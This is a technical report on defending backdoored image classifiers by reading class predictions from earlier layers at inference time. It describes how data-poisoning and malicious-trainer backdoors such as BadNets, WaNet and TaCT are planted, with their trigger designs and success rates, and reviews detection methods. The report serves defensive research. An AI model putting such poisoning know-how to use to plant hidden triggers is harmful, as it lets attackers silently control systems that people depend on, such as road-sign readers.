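# Recovering correct predictions from a backdoored model by reweighting its layers at inference time

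## What is a backdoored model, and what counts as recovering its correct answer?

A backdoored model is a machine-learning model that works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer an attacker chose whenever the input contains a hidden pattern, called the trigger. Most research on them concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. For example, a backdoored classifier for road signs might read every sign correctly except stop signs with a certain sticker, which it labels as speed limit signs.

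Defenders usually try to repair the model by retraining it or removing the parts they suspect. A smaller group of defences leaves the model's parameters unchanged and changes only how a prediction is read from it. On an image containing the trigger, the network's earlier layers can still hold evidence for the correct class after the last layers have switched to the attacker's. A defender who can extract a prediction from several layers can sometimes recover the correct answer by giving the earlier ones more weight.

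### From pixels to class scores

An image enters a classifier as a long list of numbers, the brightness and colour values of its pixels. Each layer takes the list that the previous layer produced, forms weighted sums of its entries, and passes every sum through a simple non-linear function. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the step for layer $i$ as

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

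where $a_i$ is the layer's output, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are its parameters, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. Training sets the parameters, and after that they stay fixed. In image networks the early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, which later layers combine into more complex shapes.

The last layer outputs one score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the model answers with the most probable class. Suppose a sign classifier has three classes (stop, speed limit, warning) and produces scores of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for an image. Softmax turns these into 92.6%, 4.6% and 2.8%, so the answer is "stop".

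One can split such a network at any layer. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, write it as $f(x) = g_\ell(h_\ell(x))$, where $h_\ell$ is everything up to layer $\ell$ and $g_\ell$ is the rest. Normal use requires only the final output, but anyone who can look inside the model while it runs can also read the intermediate results $h_\ell(x)$, and these defences depend on them.

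### How a backdoor gets in

If even a small number of a classifier's training examples carry a trigger and the attacker's label, the classifier can learn to give that label to any input with the trigger, while still learning the legitimate rules. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports an attack on face-recognition models that added about 50 poisoned samples to a training set of roughly 600,000. The models then gave the attacker's label to more than 90% of triggered inputs. The attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data.

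An attacker may also be the one who trains the model. Gu and colleagues studied a case where a user outsources training, receives the finished parameters, and checks them on held-out images. Those images contain no trigger, so the check doesn't reveal the backdoor. The researchers demonstrated the attack on US traffic signs with three triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The three backdoored models labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model without a backdoor. However, the bomb-trigger model's accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was 76.3%, down from 88.3%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit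 sign with 95% confidence.

The difference between the two attackers matters for any defence that reads hidden layers. An attacker who only poisons data has to accept whatever internal structure training produces, but a malicious trainer can also shape that structure or edit the parameters directly.

Six attacks come up again and again in tests of these defences:

- BadNets, the attack of Gu and colleagues, puts the same small patch on every image.
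- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, lays a faint pattern over the image.
- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, introduced, bends the whole image slightly, and human inspectors missed it far more often than patches or overlays.
- The input-aware attack, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, generates a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image generally fails on another.
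- TaCT works only on one source class: when Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, tested it, 97% of triggered images from that class went to the target class, but only 12.1% of triggered images from other classes did.
- The feature-hidden attack of Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, changes pixels by at most one brightness step and also trains the model so that triggered images look, in its internal features, like ordinary images of the target class.

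All six backdoors can work well and still be hard to notice. In *Orion*, Huang, Wang and colleagues planted each one in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers assigned between 85.9% (Blended) and 99.7% (feature-hidden) of triggered images to the target class, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 86.3% and 93.6%.

A trigger that people can hardly see can still leave a noticeable trace inside the network. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measured the traces that attacks leave in the pixels, internal features and parameters, and found that WaNet often leaves a small trace in the pixels, but its traces inside the model are not always small. A trigger's visibility is therefore a poor guide to how well a defence that reads the model's layers will work against it.

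### Three measures, and why one of them misleads

Write $T(x)$ for the triggered version of an image $x$, $y$ for its true label, $t$ for the target class, and $F$ for the whole system, meaning the model plus any defence. Then:

- clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs for which $F(x) = y$;
- attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which $F(T(x)) = t$;
- recovery accuracy is the share of triggered inputs for which $F(T(x)) = y$.

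The last two need a restriction on which images count. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) computes attack success only on images whose true class is not already the target. Without that rule, in a test set with ten equal classes, a tenth of the triggered images would belong to the target class, and labelling them correctly would count as a successful attack. With the rule, no prediction can count as both a successful attack and a recovery, so the two rates add up to at most 100%, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *BackdoorBench*. The remainder is the share of images that the model assigned to some third class.

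That third group is why a low attack success rate does not amount to recovery. Take 100 triggered images, ten classes, and a backdoor that always works. The figures here are invented for illustration:

| System | Given target class | Given true class | Given another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks a random class that is neither target nor true | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Guesses at random among the nine non-target classes | 0 | about 11 | about 89 |
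| Imperfect correction | 15 | 80 | 5 |

Ranked by attack success rate, the imperfect correction is the worst of the three defences. It is also the only one anybody would want.

Composite scores can have the same problem. Wu and colleagues report a "defense effectiveness rate", which takes the drop in attack success, subtracts any drop in clean accuracy, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. The defence in the second row would score a perfect 1 if it didn't change accuracy on ordinary images. Their other composite, the "robust improvement rate", replaces the drop in attack success with the gain in recovery accuracy. The same defence would then score 0.5, the same as no defence.

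Wu and colleagues ran thousands of pairings of attacks and defences, and the third group, measured as the shortfall from 100%, grew with the number of classes. It was smallest on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), followed by GTSRB (43 classes of German traffic signs), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). They think this is because the right label is harder to find among more candidates. Part of the shortfall must be ordinary error, since even a network of the same kind trained without a backdoor gets only 57.8% of Tiny ImageNet right. But ordinary error can't explain all of it, because that network is more accurate on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10 (98.1% against 93.7%), yet the shortfall is larger on GTSRB.

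Recovery accuracy is best judged against the model's own clean accuracy. Recovering the correct label for 55% of triggered images is a poor result on CIFAR-10 but a very good one on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy is much lower. Ahlers and colleagues divide recovery accuracy by clean accuracy in one of their experiments for this reason. Recovery accuracy should also be compared with the model's accuracy on triggered images before any defence. Their BadNets model on CIFAR-10 already gave 5.3% of triggered images their true label. For one attack on traffic signs the figure was 41.2%, and clean accuracy was only 57.3%, so the backdoor had barely worked and there was little to recover.

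Attack success can be above zero even without a backdoor, because models sometimes mistake other images for the target class. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) trained models on entirely clean labels and measured the share of triggered images they still assigned to the would-be target class. It was 0.1% for trucks mistaken for deer and 6.1% for dogs mistaken for cats. A defence that leaves 6% attack success when dogs are the source class and cats the target may therefore have removed the backdoor's effect completely.

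Papers also differ in what they call these measures. Wu and colleagues use "robust accuracy" for what this report calls recovery accuracy, and the term in *BDFirewall* (2025) is "poisoned sample accuracy". *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* uses "poison test accuracy" for the attack success rate, which is nearly the opposite quantity, and Huang and colleagues use "PA" for clean accuracy in the table that describes their attacks. Many papers also leave out some of these measures. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported attack success, while only 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. They do not list recovery accuracy among the main performance measures.

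### What the defender has to work with

The defender has typically obtained a trained model from a third party and has to use it. They can run the model and inspect its parameters and hidden layers, but they do not change the parameters and have no access to the original training data. They do not know the trigger or the target class, and often do not know whether the model has a backdoor at all. This makes clean accuracy especially important, because any loss also affects models without a backdoor.

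Papers label this position differently. Huang and colleagues call it white-box access because the defender sees everything in the model. Abad and colleagues define white-box access as including the training data, so under their scheme it would be grey-box.

The defender does have a clean reference set, a small collection of trusted and correctly labelled examples. Ahlers and colleagues use 100 images by default. Huang and colleagues mostly use 1% of the training set, or 500 images on CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues describe a clean holdout set as a standard assumption in the field, but they object to defences that need clean examples from the original training data, because someone who downloads a public model rarely has any. Requiring new examples of the same kind is more realistic. These seem easy enough to collect for road signs, though getting a few hundred trustworthy labels for a specialised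 medical classifier might be difficult.

### Rejecting or correcting

A defence that flags an input as suspicious can refuse to answer or try to give the correct answer. Wu and colleagues treat these as two separate kinds of inference-time defence, detection and correction, and far more work has gone into detection.

Driving offers the clearest case for correcting a backdoored model's prediction rather than rejecting the input. Ahlers and colleagues consider a car whose backdoored classifier is shown a stop sign with a sticker on it. If the classifier outputs "speed limit", the car may drive through the junction. Rejecting the image doesn't solve this, because the sign still applies and the car has no signal to stop. Rejection would also make the attack easier, since a sticker could do harm just by preventing the classifier from giving an answer.

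False alarms are another reason to correct suspicious inputs rather than reject them. Huang and colleagues set their detection threshold so that 95% of the clean reference images pass, so about one ordinary image in twenty raises an alarm. A system that rejects suspicious inputs gives no answer on any of those images, while one that corrects them may still give the right answer.

Correction is worthwhile when the system must act on every input and no person is available to take over. In other settings, withholding a prediction can be better. A door with a face-recognition lock, the kind of system Chen and colleagues had in mind, can stay shut and call a guard, and a confident wrong guess about who is outside would be worse than no guess.

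### What "without retraining" allows

Strictly, "without retraining" could rule out all training, and some researchers read it that way. Ahlers and colleagues, for example, train nothing and repair the hidden features instead of reweighting class scores. Reweighting needs a looser reading because hidden layers don't produce class scores. The defender usually has to attach internal classifiers, small readouts that each predict the class from one layer, and train them on some data.

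The defender may therefore add to the original model but may not change its parameters. The defender may train readouts on the clean reference set and choose how much each layer counts. Fine-tuning the model on clean data and pruning suspicious neurons are excluded, however little computation either takes. Huang and colleagues follow this rule, with readouts that add about 0.2 million parameters to a network of 15.3 million.

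Freezing the model is practical for users who lack the resources to retrain it, and they can restore the original model at any time by removing the readouts. But the backdoor is still there. Anyone who runs the same model in the ordinary way gets the attacker's answer, and the readouts can only use features from a network trained on poisoned data.

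## Does the correct answer survive in the earlier layers of an image classifier?

The correct answer survives in the earlier layers for many triggered images, at least in the small image classifiers that researchers have tested most. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) attached internal classifiers to a backdoored network. One of them, about 60% of the way through the computation, labeled 87% of triggered images correctly, compared with 12% for the network's final output.

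Later studies agree that a trigger usually changes the answer late in the network. But most of them measured the layer at which triggered images start to resemble the target class, and that doesn't show how deep in the network their true class can still be read.

### Overthinking

Kaya and colleagues mainly studied wasted computation, with backdoors as a side case. They froze the parameters of trained image classifiers and attached six internal classifiers to each network, at the points where it had done about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its computation. They kept the internal classifiers very simple so that the predictions would mostly reflect what the network had computed by that point, rather than what the internal classifiers added.

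Write $\hat{y}_i$ for the prediction of internal classifier $i$, $\hat{y}_{\text{final}}$ for the network's output, and $y$ for the true label. The network "overthinks" an image if $\hat{y}_i = y$ for some $i$, meaning that it could have stopped there. Usually the extra layers only waste time. Sometimes they do harm, because a later layer overturns the correct answer:

$$\hat{y}_i = y \neq \hat{y}_{\text{final}}.$$

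Even a network without a backdoor can classify an image correctly at an internal layer and then output the wrong answer. Kaya and colleagues call this the destructive effect. They tested VGG-16, a widely used image network, on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and its output was right for 59% of images. For another 16%, the output was wrong but at least one internal classifier was right. On the easier CIFAR-10, this happened for about 4% of images.

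In one example, the network labelled a photograph of a banana as ice cream. The first internal classifier relied on the general shape and correctly predicted "banana", while the final output relied on finer details, such as the exposed top of the fruit.

### What a trigger does to the internal predictions

A backdoor can produce the destructive effect on demand. Kaya and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with a small white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger and "dog" as the target class. Clean accuracy was 92%. On triggered images, the later readouts gave these results:

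| Readout | Share of computation done | Triggered images given their true label | Minimum with dog images left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal classifier 4 | about 60% | 87% | 86% |
| Internal classifier 5 | about 75% | 76% | 73% |
| Internal classifier 6 | about 90% | 38% | 31% |
| Output | 100% | 12% | 2% |

The last column corrects the published figures. The output was right for 12% of triggered images and was "dog" for 98%. These add up to more than 100%, so the test must have included pictures of dogs. Dogs make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so they can account for at most 10 percentage points in each row. Without them, the output was almost never right, while the fourth internal classifier was still right for at least 86% of images.

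The fourth internal classifier did nearly as well on triggered images as the whole network did on ordinary ones, and most of the loss of accuracy came in the last quarter of the computation. This is the most direct evidence for the idea behind reweighting, but it comes from one network, one dataset and one very simple trigger. Kaya and colleagues also trained their internal classifiers on the training set, which is far larger than the few hundred trusted images a defender typically has.

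### Do other attacks follow the same pattern?

Huang and colleagues trained internal classifiers on their small clean reference set and plotted the accuracy of each, from the shallowest to the deepest, for all six attacks they planted in CIFAR-10 models. On ordinary images, accuracy was already high in the shallow layers and rose steadily. Under every attack, accuracy on triggered images started low and climbed steeply in the deep layers.

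In a model with a working backdoor, accuracy on the true label should fall with depth, so a rising curve must measure how often a readout gives the target class. These curves therefore show that the attack does not succeed in shallow layers, but not that the shallow readouts gave the true label, since a readout can miss the target class and still pick a third class that is also wrong.

Huang and colleagues' attempt to restore the labels is better evidence. They take a vote among the internal classifiers that disagree with the output, which can only work if several of them predict the true class. The vote restored the correct label for most images under five of the six attacks. It failed under TaCT, which works on only one source class. Huang and colleagues think TaCT makes the boundaries between classes more complicated, so predictions from shallow layers vary more even on ordinary images.

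They also found that when an internal classifier disagrees with the output, it tends to be more confident on triggered images than on ordinary ones. This makes sense because ordinary images that cause such disagreement are usually hard to classify. Kaya and colleagues found that correct internal answers had an average confidence of about 0.3 when the network later overturned them and about 0.6 otherwise. A triggered image, however, may be an easy picture of a cat with a patch in the corner, and a classifier on an early layer can still recognise the cat.

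The shallow layers do respond to the trigger, though. Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. For an ordinary image, the highlighted area gradually narrowed to the object from shallow to deep layers. For a triggered image, it covered both the object and the trigger in shallow layers, but only the trigger in deep ones. They show only one image of each kind, so this illustrates the pattern but doesn't measure how common it is.

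If early layers already respond to the trigger, short-cuts between layers may explain why it changes the answer only later. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues observed in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* that backdoored models develop short-cuts from shallow layers to deep ones. An early layer could detect a simple pattern such as a white square, and the signal could mainly affect the class scores much deeper in the network. This remains a guess, because nobody in these studies traced that path for an individual image.

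Backdoors tend to take over in the later layers, but not always. *Mind Your Heart* (2022) describes an attack in which triggered images already resemble target-class images at an internal layer.

### How triggered images move towards the target class

Instead of training readouts, some researchers compare the hidden features directly. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, take a set $X_t$ of ordinary images of the target class and average their features at each layer $\ell$:

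$$\hat{a}_t^\ell = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{x_i \in X_t} a_i^\ell.$$

They then compute the cosine similarity between this average and the features of a new image. The similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Jebreel and colleagues compared ordinary images of the target class with triggered images, using six attacks, two datasets and two types of network. In the second half of a network, the ordinary images move towards their class average first, and the triggered images catch up once the trigger takes effect. The gap is largest at what they call the critical layer, which is often not the last layer before the final classification.

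The choice of layer matters a lot for detection. The detector flags an image if its similarity to the target class is unusually low. On a ResNet-18, another common image network, divided into ten blocks, it caught 98.1% of WaNet images using features from block 8 and none using block 10. For the input-aware attack, the figures were 99.7% and 2.4%. With BadNets on traffic signs, it caught only 1.3% of triggered images using the last feature layer, but 99.99% using the layers the method selected.

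Jebreel and colleagues locate these layers using only clean images. They look for the layer where images of the target class make their largest jump towards the class average. The critical layer was that layer or one of the two before it in every case except the WaNet attack on traffic signs with one of the networks.

The catching up may not always happen. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that, for most of the attacks it tested, triggered images resembled target-class images less in the 13th and 17th layers than in earlier ones. The input-aware attack was one of the exceptions. The paper used a different similarity measure, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

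Both comparisons use only the target class as a reference. An image can be far from "dog" without being close to "cat", so a readout at the critical layer may not give the true class even when the gap there is large.

A method called TED (Topological Evolution Dynamics) gets a little closer, because it also takes the other classes into account. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*. At each layer, it sorts a set of clean images by how close their features are to those of the new image, and records the position of the first one whose label matches the model's final answer $c$. If $v_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest clean image and $y(v_{(k)})$ is its label, the rank is

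$$R_\ell(x) = \min\{k : y(v_{(k)}) = c\}.$$

Suppose the model classifies an image as a dog. The image's rank at a given layer is the position of the first dog when the clean images are sorted from closest to farthest. The rank is 1 if the closest clean image is a dog, and 41 if 40 other animals are closer. An ordinary dog picture tends to keep a stable rank through the network, while a cat picture containing the trigger typically starts out near the benign classes and shifts towards the dogs in deeper layers.

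Le, Zhang and colleagues (*TED++*, 2025) found that triggered images can also leave the region that ordinary images occupy. They picture the clean features of each class as lying inside a thin tube, and they plotted four layers of a ResNet-18 under the Trojan attack. In the first plot, all the triggered and clean images are inside the tube. In the second, the triggered images begin to drift out, and in the third most of them are outside. In the fourth, they rejoin the clean images.

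TED misses much of this drift because it uses only which clean images are nearest, not how far away they are. An image can be far outside the tube while its nearest clean neighbour still belongs to the target class. TED++ corrects this by giving the worst possible rank to any image outside the tube. With five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, this raised the detection score for the Trojan attack from 0.63 to 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average over nine attacks rose from 0.83 to 0.97. But plain TED did better on Blended (0.99 against 0.92) and WaNet (0.97 against 0.92), so leaving the tube isn't the clearest sign of every attack. *TED-LaST* (2025) also warns that attackers can distort the patterns that TED relies on.

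The drift is a problem for reweighting because a defender trains the internal classifiers only on clean images, so their class scores for features outside the tube are extrapolations. The most useful layers should be deep enough to recognise the object but shallow enough that the triggered image still looks normal. The white-square experiment clearly had such a layer, though there may not be one for every attack.

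### Do the last layers lose the true class?

An experiment in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the network does not represent the correct answer in its earlier layers and then lose it, even though the 87%, 76%, 38%, 12% sequence suggests that it does.

They assumed a better-informed defender who had already detected the backdoor, identified the target class and estimated the trigger. For every other class, they took 100 clean images, added the estimated trigger, and ran them through the backdoored network. They then fitted a statistical model to each class's features. When the network classified a new image as the target class, they checked which of these models fitted the image's features best.

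The table gives their results for attacks that poisoned images from all nine non-target classes of CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | Attack success rate | True class found at the next-to-last layer | True class found four convolutional layers earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard pattern | 99.5% | 69.5% | 49.3% |
| Single bright pixel | 95.7% | 63.2% | 37.1% |
| Small white box | 95.0% | 89.5% | 63.5% |

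Even right before the output, the features contained enough information to identify the true class of most triggered images. The true class was easier to identify from the deeper layer, including when the attack poisoned only one source class. But Li and colleagues shrank the earlier layers' features by methods such as averaging, so those layers might hold more information than the last column indicates.

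The result probably differs from Kaya and colleagues' because the readouts were trained differently. Both experiments included a trigger that was a small white square in the bottom right corner. A readout trained without the trigger predicted the true class for 38% of triggered images after 90% of the network's computation. One trained on images with an estimated trigger predicted it for 89.5% at the next-to-last layer. The networks were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the gap is large. The trigger seems to add a strong signal for the target class without erasing the differences between a triggered cat and a triggered truck, so a readout trained with that signal present can learn to discount it.

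If that's right, the sharp drop in the table of internal predictions shows where the trigger overwhelms an ordinary readout, not where the network discards the object. Early layers are useful to a defender who doesn't know the trigger, since the trigger has less influence on the class scores there, but they don't necessarily contain more information about the true class than later layers.

A successful readout is weak evidence about how the network works. Finding the true class in a layer's features proves that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. In Li and colleagues' models, the output was the target class almost regardless of the true class. Whether later layers use the information hardly matters for recovering labels, since the defender only needs to be able to read it.

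There is some evidence that the network's own computation still responds to the true class. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work that started from triggered images and searched for small pixel changes that would change the prediction. The prediction often returned to the original class, although this took many more steps than changing the prediction on an ordinary image. This suggests that the true class remains a close alternative to the attacker's class, even at the output.

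### Images that averages hide

An accuracy of 87% at one layer doesn't show how many of the other 13% of images were readable at an earlier layer and how many were never readable.

Kaya and colleagues didn't publish that breakdown for triggered images, but they did for ordinary ones. For each Tiny ImageNet picture, they recorded the first point at which their VGG-16 was right:

- 59% of images were first right at one of internal classifiers 1 to 4, including 24% at the very first;
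- 12% were first right at internal classifier 5 or 6;
- 4% were right only at the output;
- 25% were never right.

They found that the images recognised in the early layers were typical examples of their class, while those that needed more layers were less typical, for instance because something hid part of the animal or the camera had zoomed out.

Suppose a trigger took control of this network just after the fourth internal classifier, roughly where the trouble began on CIFAR-10. The 16% of images that are first classified correctly after that point would then have no correct prediction anywhere in the network. Without the trigger, the output would have been right for three quarters of them, which is 12% of all images and about a fifth of those the model normally gets right.

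Picking the best of the four early predictions could not recover any of those images. Adding up the class scores might recover a few, because the true class could be a close second at several layers without ranking first at any. But 59% overstates what a defender could get from the early layers, because it counts an image if any of the four predictions is right, and the defender doesn't know which one is right.

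The loss should be smaller on CIFAR-10, where 95% of ordinary images don't need the full depth of the network. Most of the evidence that the correct answer survives comes from that dataset, so the early layers would probably be less dependable on a harder task than this evidence suggests.

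## How can class scores be read from a hidden layer?

In most image classifiers, a hidden layer outputs a feature map, a stack of small grids that each show where in the image one learned pattern appears. The usual method is to train an internal classifier that turns this map into class scores. Simpler methods only compare the features with those of labelled examples. In transformers, the defender can also reuse the model's final classifier.

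### Training an internal classifier

Kaya and colleagues designed the internal classifier that Huang and colleagues adopted with few changes. It shrinks the feature map and then applies a single fully connected layer.

Take a layer whose feature map has 256 grids of 8 by 8. Pooling divides each grid into 16 blocks and replaces each block with one number, which leaves a grid of 4 by 4. That number mixes the block's largest value with its average,

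$$m = \alpha \cdot \max(\text{block}) + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{mean}(\text{block}),$$

and training sets the proportion $\alpha$. Grids of 4 by 4 or smaller stay as they are. The pooled map, written out as a list, has 256 × 16 = 4,096 entries. The fully connected layer then computes the class scores

$$s^\ell(x) = W_\ell\, M_\ell(h_\ell(x)) + b_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the layer's output, $M_\ell$ is the pooling, and $W_\ell$ has one row per class. With ten classes, $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ hold 40,970 numbers.

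Softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p^\ell$. Training then minimises the cross-entropy over the clean reference set $D$:

$$L_\ell = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p^\ell_y(x).$$

An image adds 0.11 to the sum if the readout gives its true class a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gives 10%. Training adjusts only $W_\ell$, $b_\ell$ and $\alpha$. Both teams trained for 25 passes over their data.

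The pooling keeps the readouts small. Kaya and colleagues' internal classifiers made a network at most about 3 times as large, but without pooling they would have made it up to about 18 times as large.

The training images must be free of the trigger. A readout trained on poisoned images with the attacker's labels would learn the backdoor too.

Freezing the model makes the readouts less accurate. *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (2024) distinguishes disjoint training, which trains the internal classifiers after the model is finished, from joint training, which trains everything at once, and from a mixture of the two. A defender who can't change the model can use only disjoint training. On Tiny ImageNet, Kaya and colleagues found that the best internal classifier in a Wide ResNet reached 54.6% accuracy on the frozen network and 62.2% with joint training. For VGG-16, the figures were 59.3%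 and 63.1%. They attribute the gap to ordinary training, which improves only the final prediction, so the earlier features don't have to suit a simple classifier.

### Readouts that need no training

The simplest alternative compares an image with the average features of each class. Let $\mu_c^\ell$ be the average of $h_\ell(x)$ over the reference images of class $c$. The nearest-centroid readout scores each class by how close the new image is to its average:

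$$s_c^\ell(x) = -\lVert h_\ell(x) - \mu_c^\ell \rVert^2 = 2\,\mu_c^\ell \cdot h_\ell(x) - \lVert \mu_c^\ell \rVert^2 - \lVert h_\ell(x) \rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is predicted. The rest is a fully connected layer whose weights come directly from the averages. Jebreel and colleagues' detector uses such an average, but only for the target class.

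A nearest-centroid readout takes seconds to build and has nothing to tune, but it gives all features equal weight. A feature that varies a lot with background brightness, for example, can outweigh the features that separate cats from dogs. A trained readout can learn to give that feature little weight.

Class scores can also come from the labels of similar training images. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) searched every layer for the 75 training images whose features were closest to those of the new image, and collected their labels. For a single layer, the share of neighbours with label $c$ can serve as the score for class $c$. They pooled the labels from all layers, and this method was about as accurate as the network itself on ordinary images, with 99.1% against 99.2% on handwritten digits and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs.

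They searched the whole training set for neighbours, but a defender against backdoors typically doesn't have it. Using it would also be a bad idea, because the closest neighbours of a triggered image might be poisoned images with the attacker's label. The clean reference set avoids this but is much smaller. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, there are 50 per class, so even in the best case a third of 75 neighbours would have the wrong label. The defender therefore has to use fewer neighbours, which makes the scores coarser.

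### Reusing the model's own classifier

In a network like VGG-16, the final classifier doesn't fit the earlier layers, because their feature maps have different sizes. Transformers are different. Each of their layers takes a list of numbers of fixed length and adds an update to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

The final classifier therefore accepts the output of any layer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist tried this on the language model GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and called it the logit lens. It computes

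$$s^\ell(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell(x)),$$

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step and $W_{\text{out}}$ is its final classifier. This amounts to setting all the remaining updates to zero. GPT-2 often had a good guess at the next word by the middle layers, while the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense.

The sizes match, but that doesn't guarantee sensible scores. nostalgebraist points out that a network could rotate its features at every layer and still compute the same answer, in which case the logit lens would fail. Because each layer adds an update to its input, the network can easily keep one format throughout, but it doesn't have to.

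The method also works on vision transformers. These cut an image into patches and process a list of numbers for each patch, plus one for an extra "class token" used to compute the model's answer. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) applied the final classifier to these lists at every block of seven such models. In all seven, the true class rose in the ranking from block to block on average. In the last block, more images had at least one patch that scored the true class highest than the model classified correctly, so some misclassified images still had such a patch. None of these images had triggers.

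Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used the same readout on blurred and noisy images in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. After they fine-tuned the model on such images, the correct class first had the highest score at an earlier layer than before.

Early scores from the logit lens are often badly scaled. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured how far its average predictions differed from the model's final ones. In the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the gap between the final predictions of a small and a much larger model from another family was 0.0068 bits. They give several reasons:

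- The later updates don't average out to zero, so leaving them out shifts the scores in a consistent direction.
- A few features have extremely high variance, and they are spread unevenly over the layers.
- The way features vary together drifts with depth, often with a sharp change at the last layer.

In an image classifier, the first problem might show up as an early layer that favours "truck" for nearly every picture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that early predictions tend to spread the probability over many answers.

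Belrose and colleagues' correction, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a shift $b_\ell$ for each layer and applies the logit lens to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$. It is trained to match the model's final output rather than the true labels, so a defender could train it on unlabelled images, provided none carried the trigger. However, it would copy the model's ordinary mistakes.

The tuned lens isn't obviously better than a new readout for a classifier with few classes. In a vision transformer with 768 features per token, the tuned lens's matrix $A_\ell$ has about 590,000 entries, while a new ten-class readout needs only 7,680 weights. The tuned lens saves parameters in language models because a new readout there would need weights for tens of thousands of words.

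Vilas and colleagues compared the logit lens with separately trained linear readouts. The trained readouts were generally more accurate in some of the inner layers, but their scores didn't predict which patches mattered to the model's decision. This limitation hardly matters to a defender who only wants the right label. The logit lens also relies on the model's final classifier, which was trained on poisoned data, whereas a new readout learns its weights from clean images alone.

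### Where to put the readouts, and how many

Kaya and colleagues placed their six internal classifiers by share of computation, while Huang and colleagues spaced theirs equally over the layers. Huang and colleagues reasoned that classifiers placed only in shallow layers would be wrong about both ordinary and triggered images, and that those placed only in deep layers would all agree with the model's output.

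In tests against BadNets on CIFAR-10 with up to about 14 readouts, detection worked best with 4 to 6. Too few readouts can miss the change in prediction, and when readouts are close together, neighbouring ones differ too little to show it.

The best number for recovering labels may be different, since Huang and colleagues ran this test only for detection. Recovery depends on having accurate readouts before the trigger takes over. In Kaya and colleagues' backdoored VGG-16, four of the six readouts came before the sharp drop. Other networks may have fewer accurate readouts that early. On Tiny ImageNet, the internal classifier that came closest to 80% of the network's own accuracy was the third in VGG-16 but the fifth in the Wide ResNet, three quarters of the way through the computation. If a trigger took over in the Wide ResNet as early as it did in the VGG-16, few useful readouts would come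 before it.

### How much clean data the readouts need

Huang and colleagues tested detection with reference sets of different sizes. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the share of triggered images they caught was:

| Share of training set | Images | Triggered images caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 33.4% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 93.4% |
| 1% | 500 | 97.8% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 99.4% |

The collapse at 50 images looks like an outlier. With the same number, the detector still caught 93.2% to 99.4% of triggered images under the other five attacks.

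Detecting triggered images is easier than labelling them correctly. In the traffic-sign experiments, 0.1% of the training set is 39 images for 43 classes, so at least four classes have no examples. The detector still caught 87.6% to 98.8% of triggered images, because a readout's prediction only has to differ from the model's output for an image to be suspect. But a readout can't recover the correct label for a class that is missing from its training examples.

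The small set also caused many false alarms. The published precision figures imply that the detector flagged roughly 30% to 35% of ordinary traffic signs, although its threshold let 95% of the reference images pass. This probably happened because the readouts had memorised the same few images used to set the threshold.
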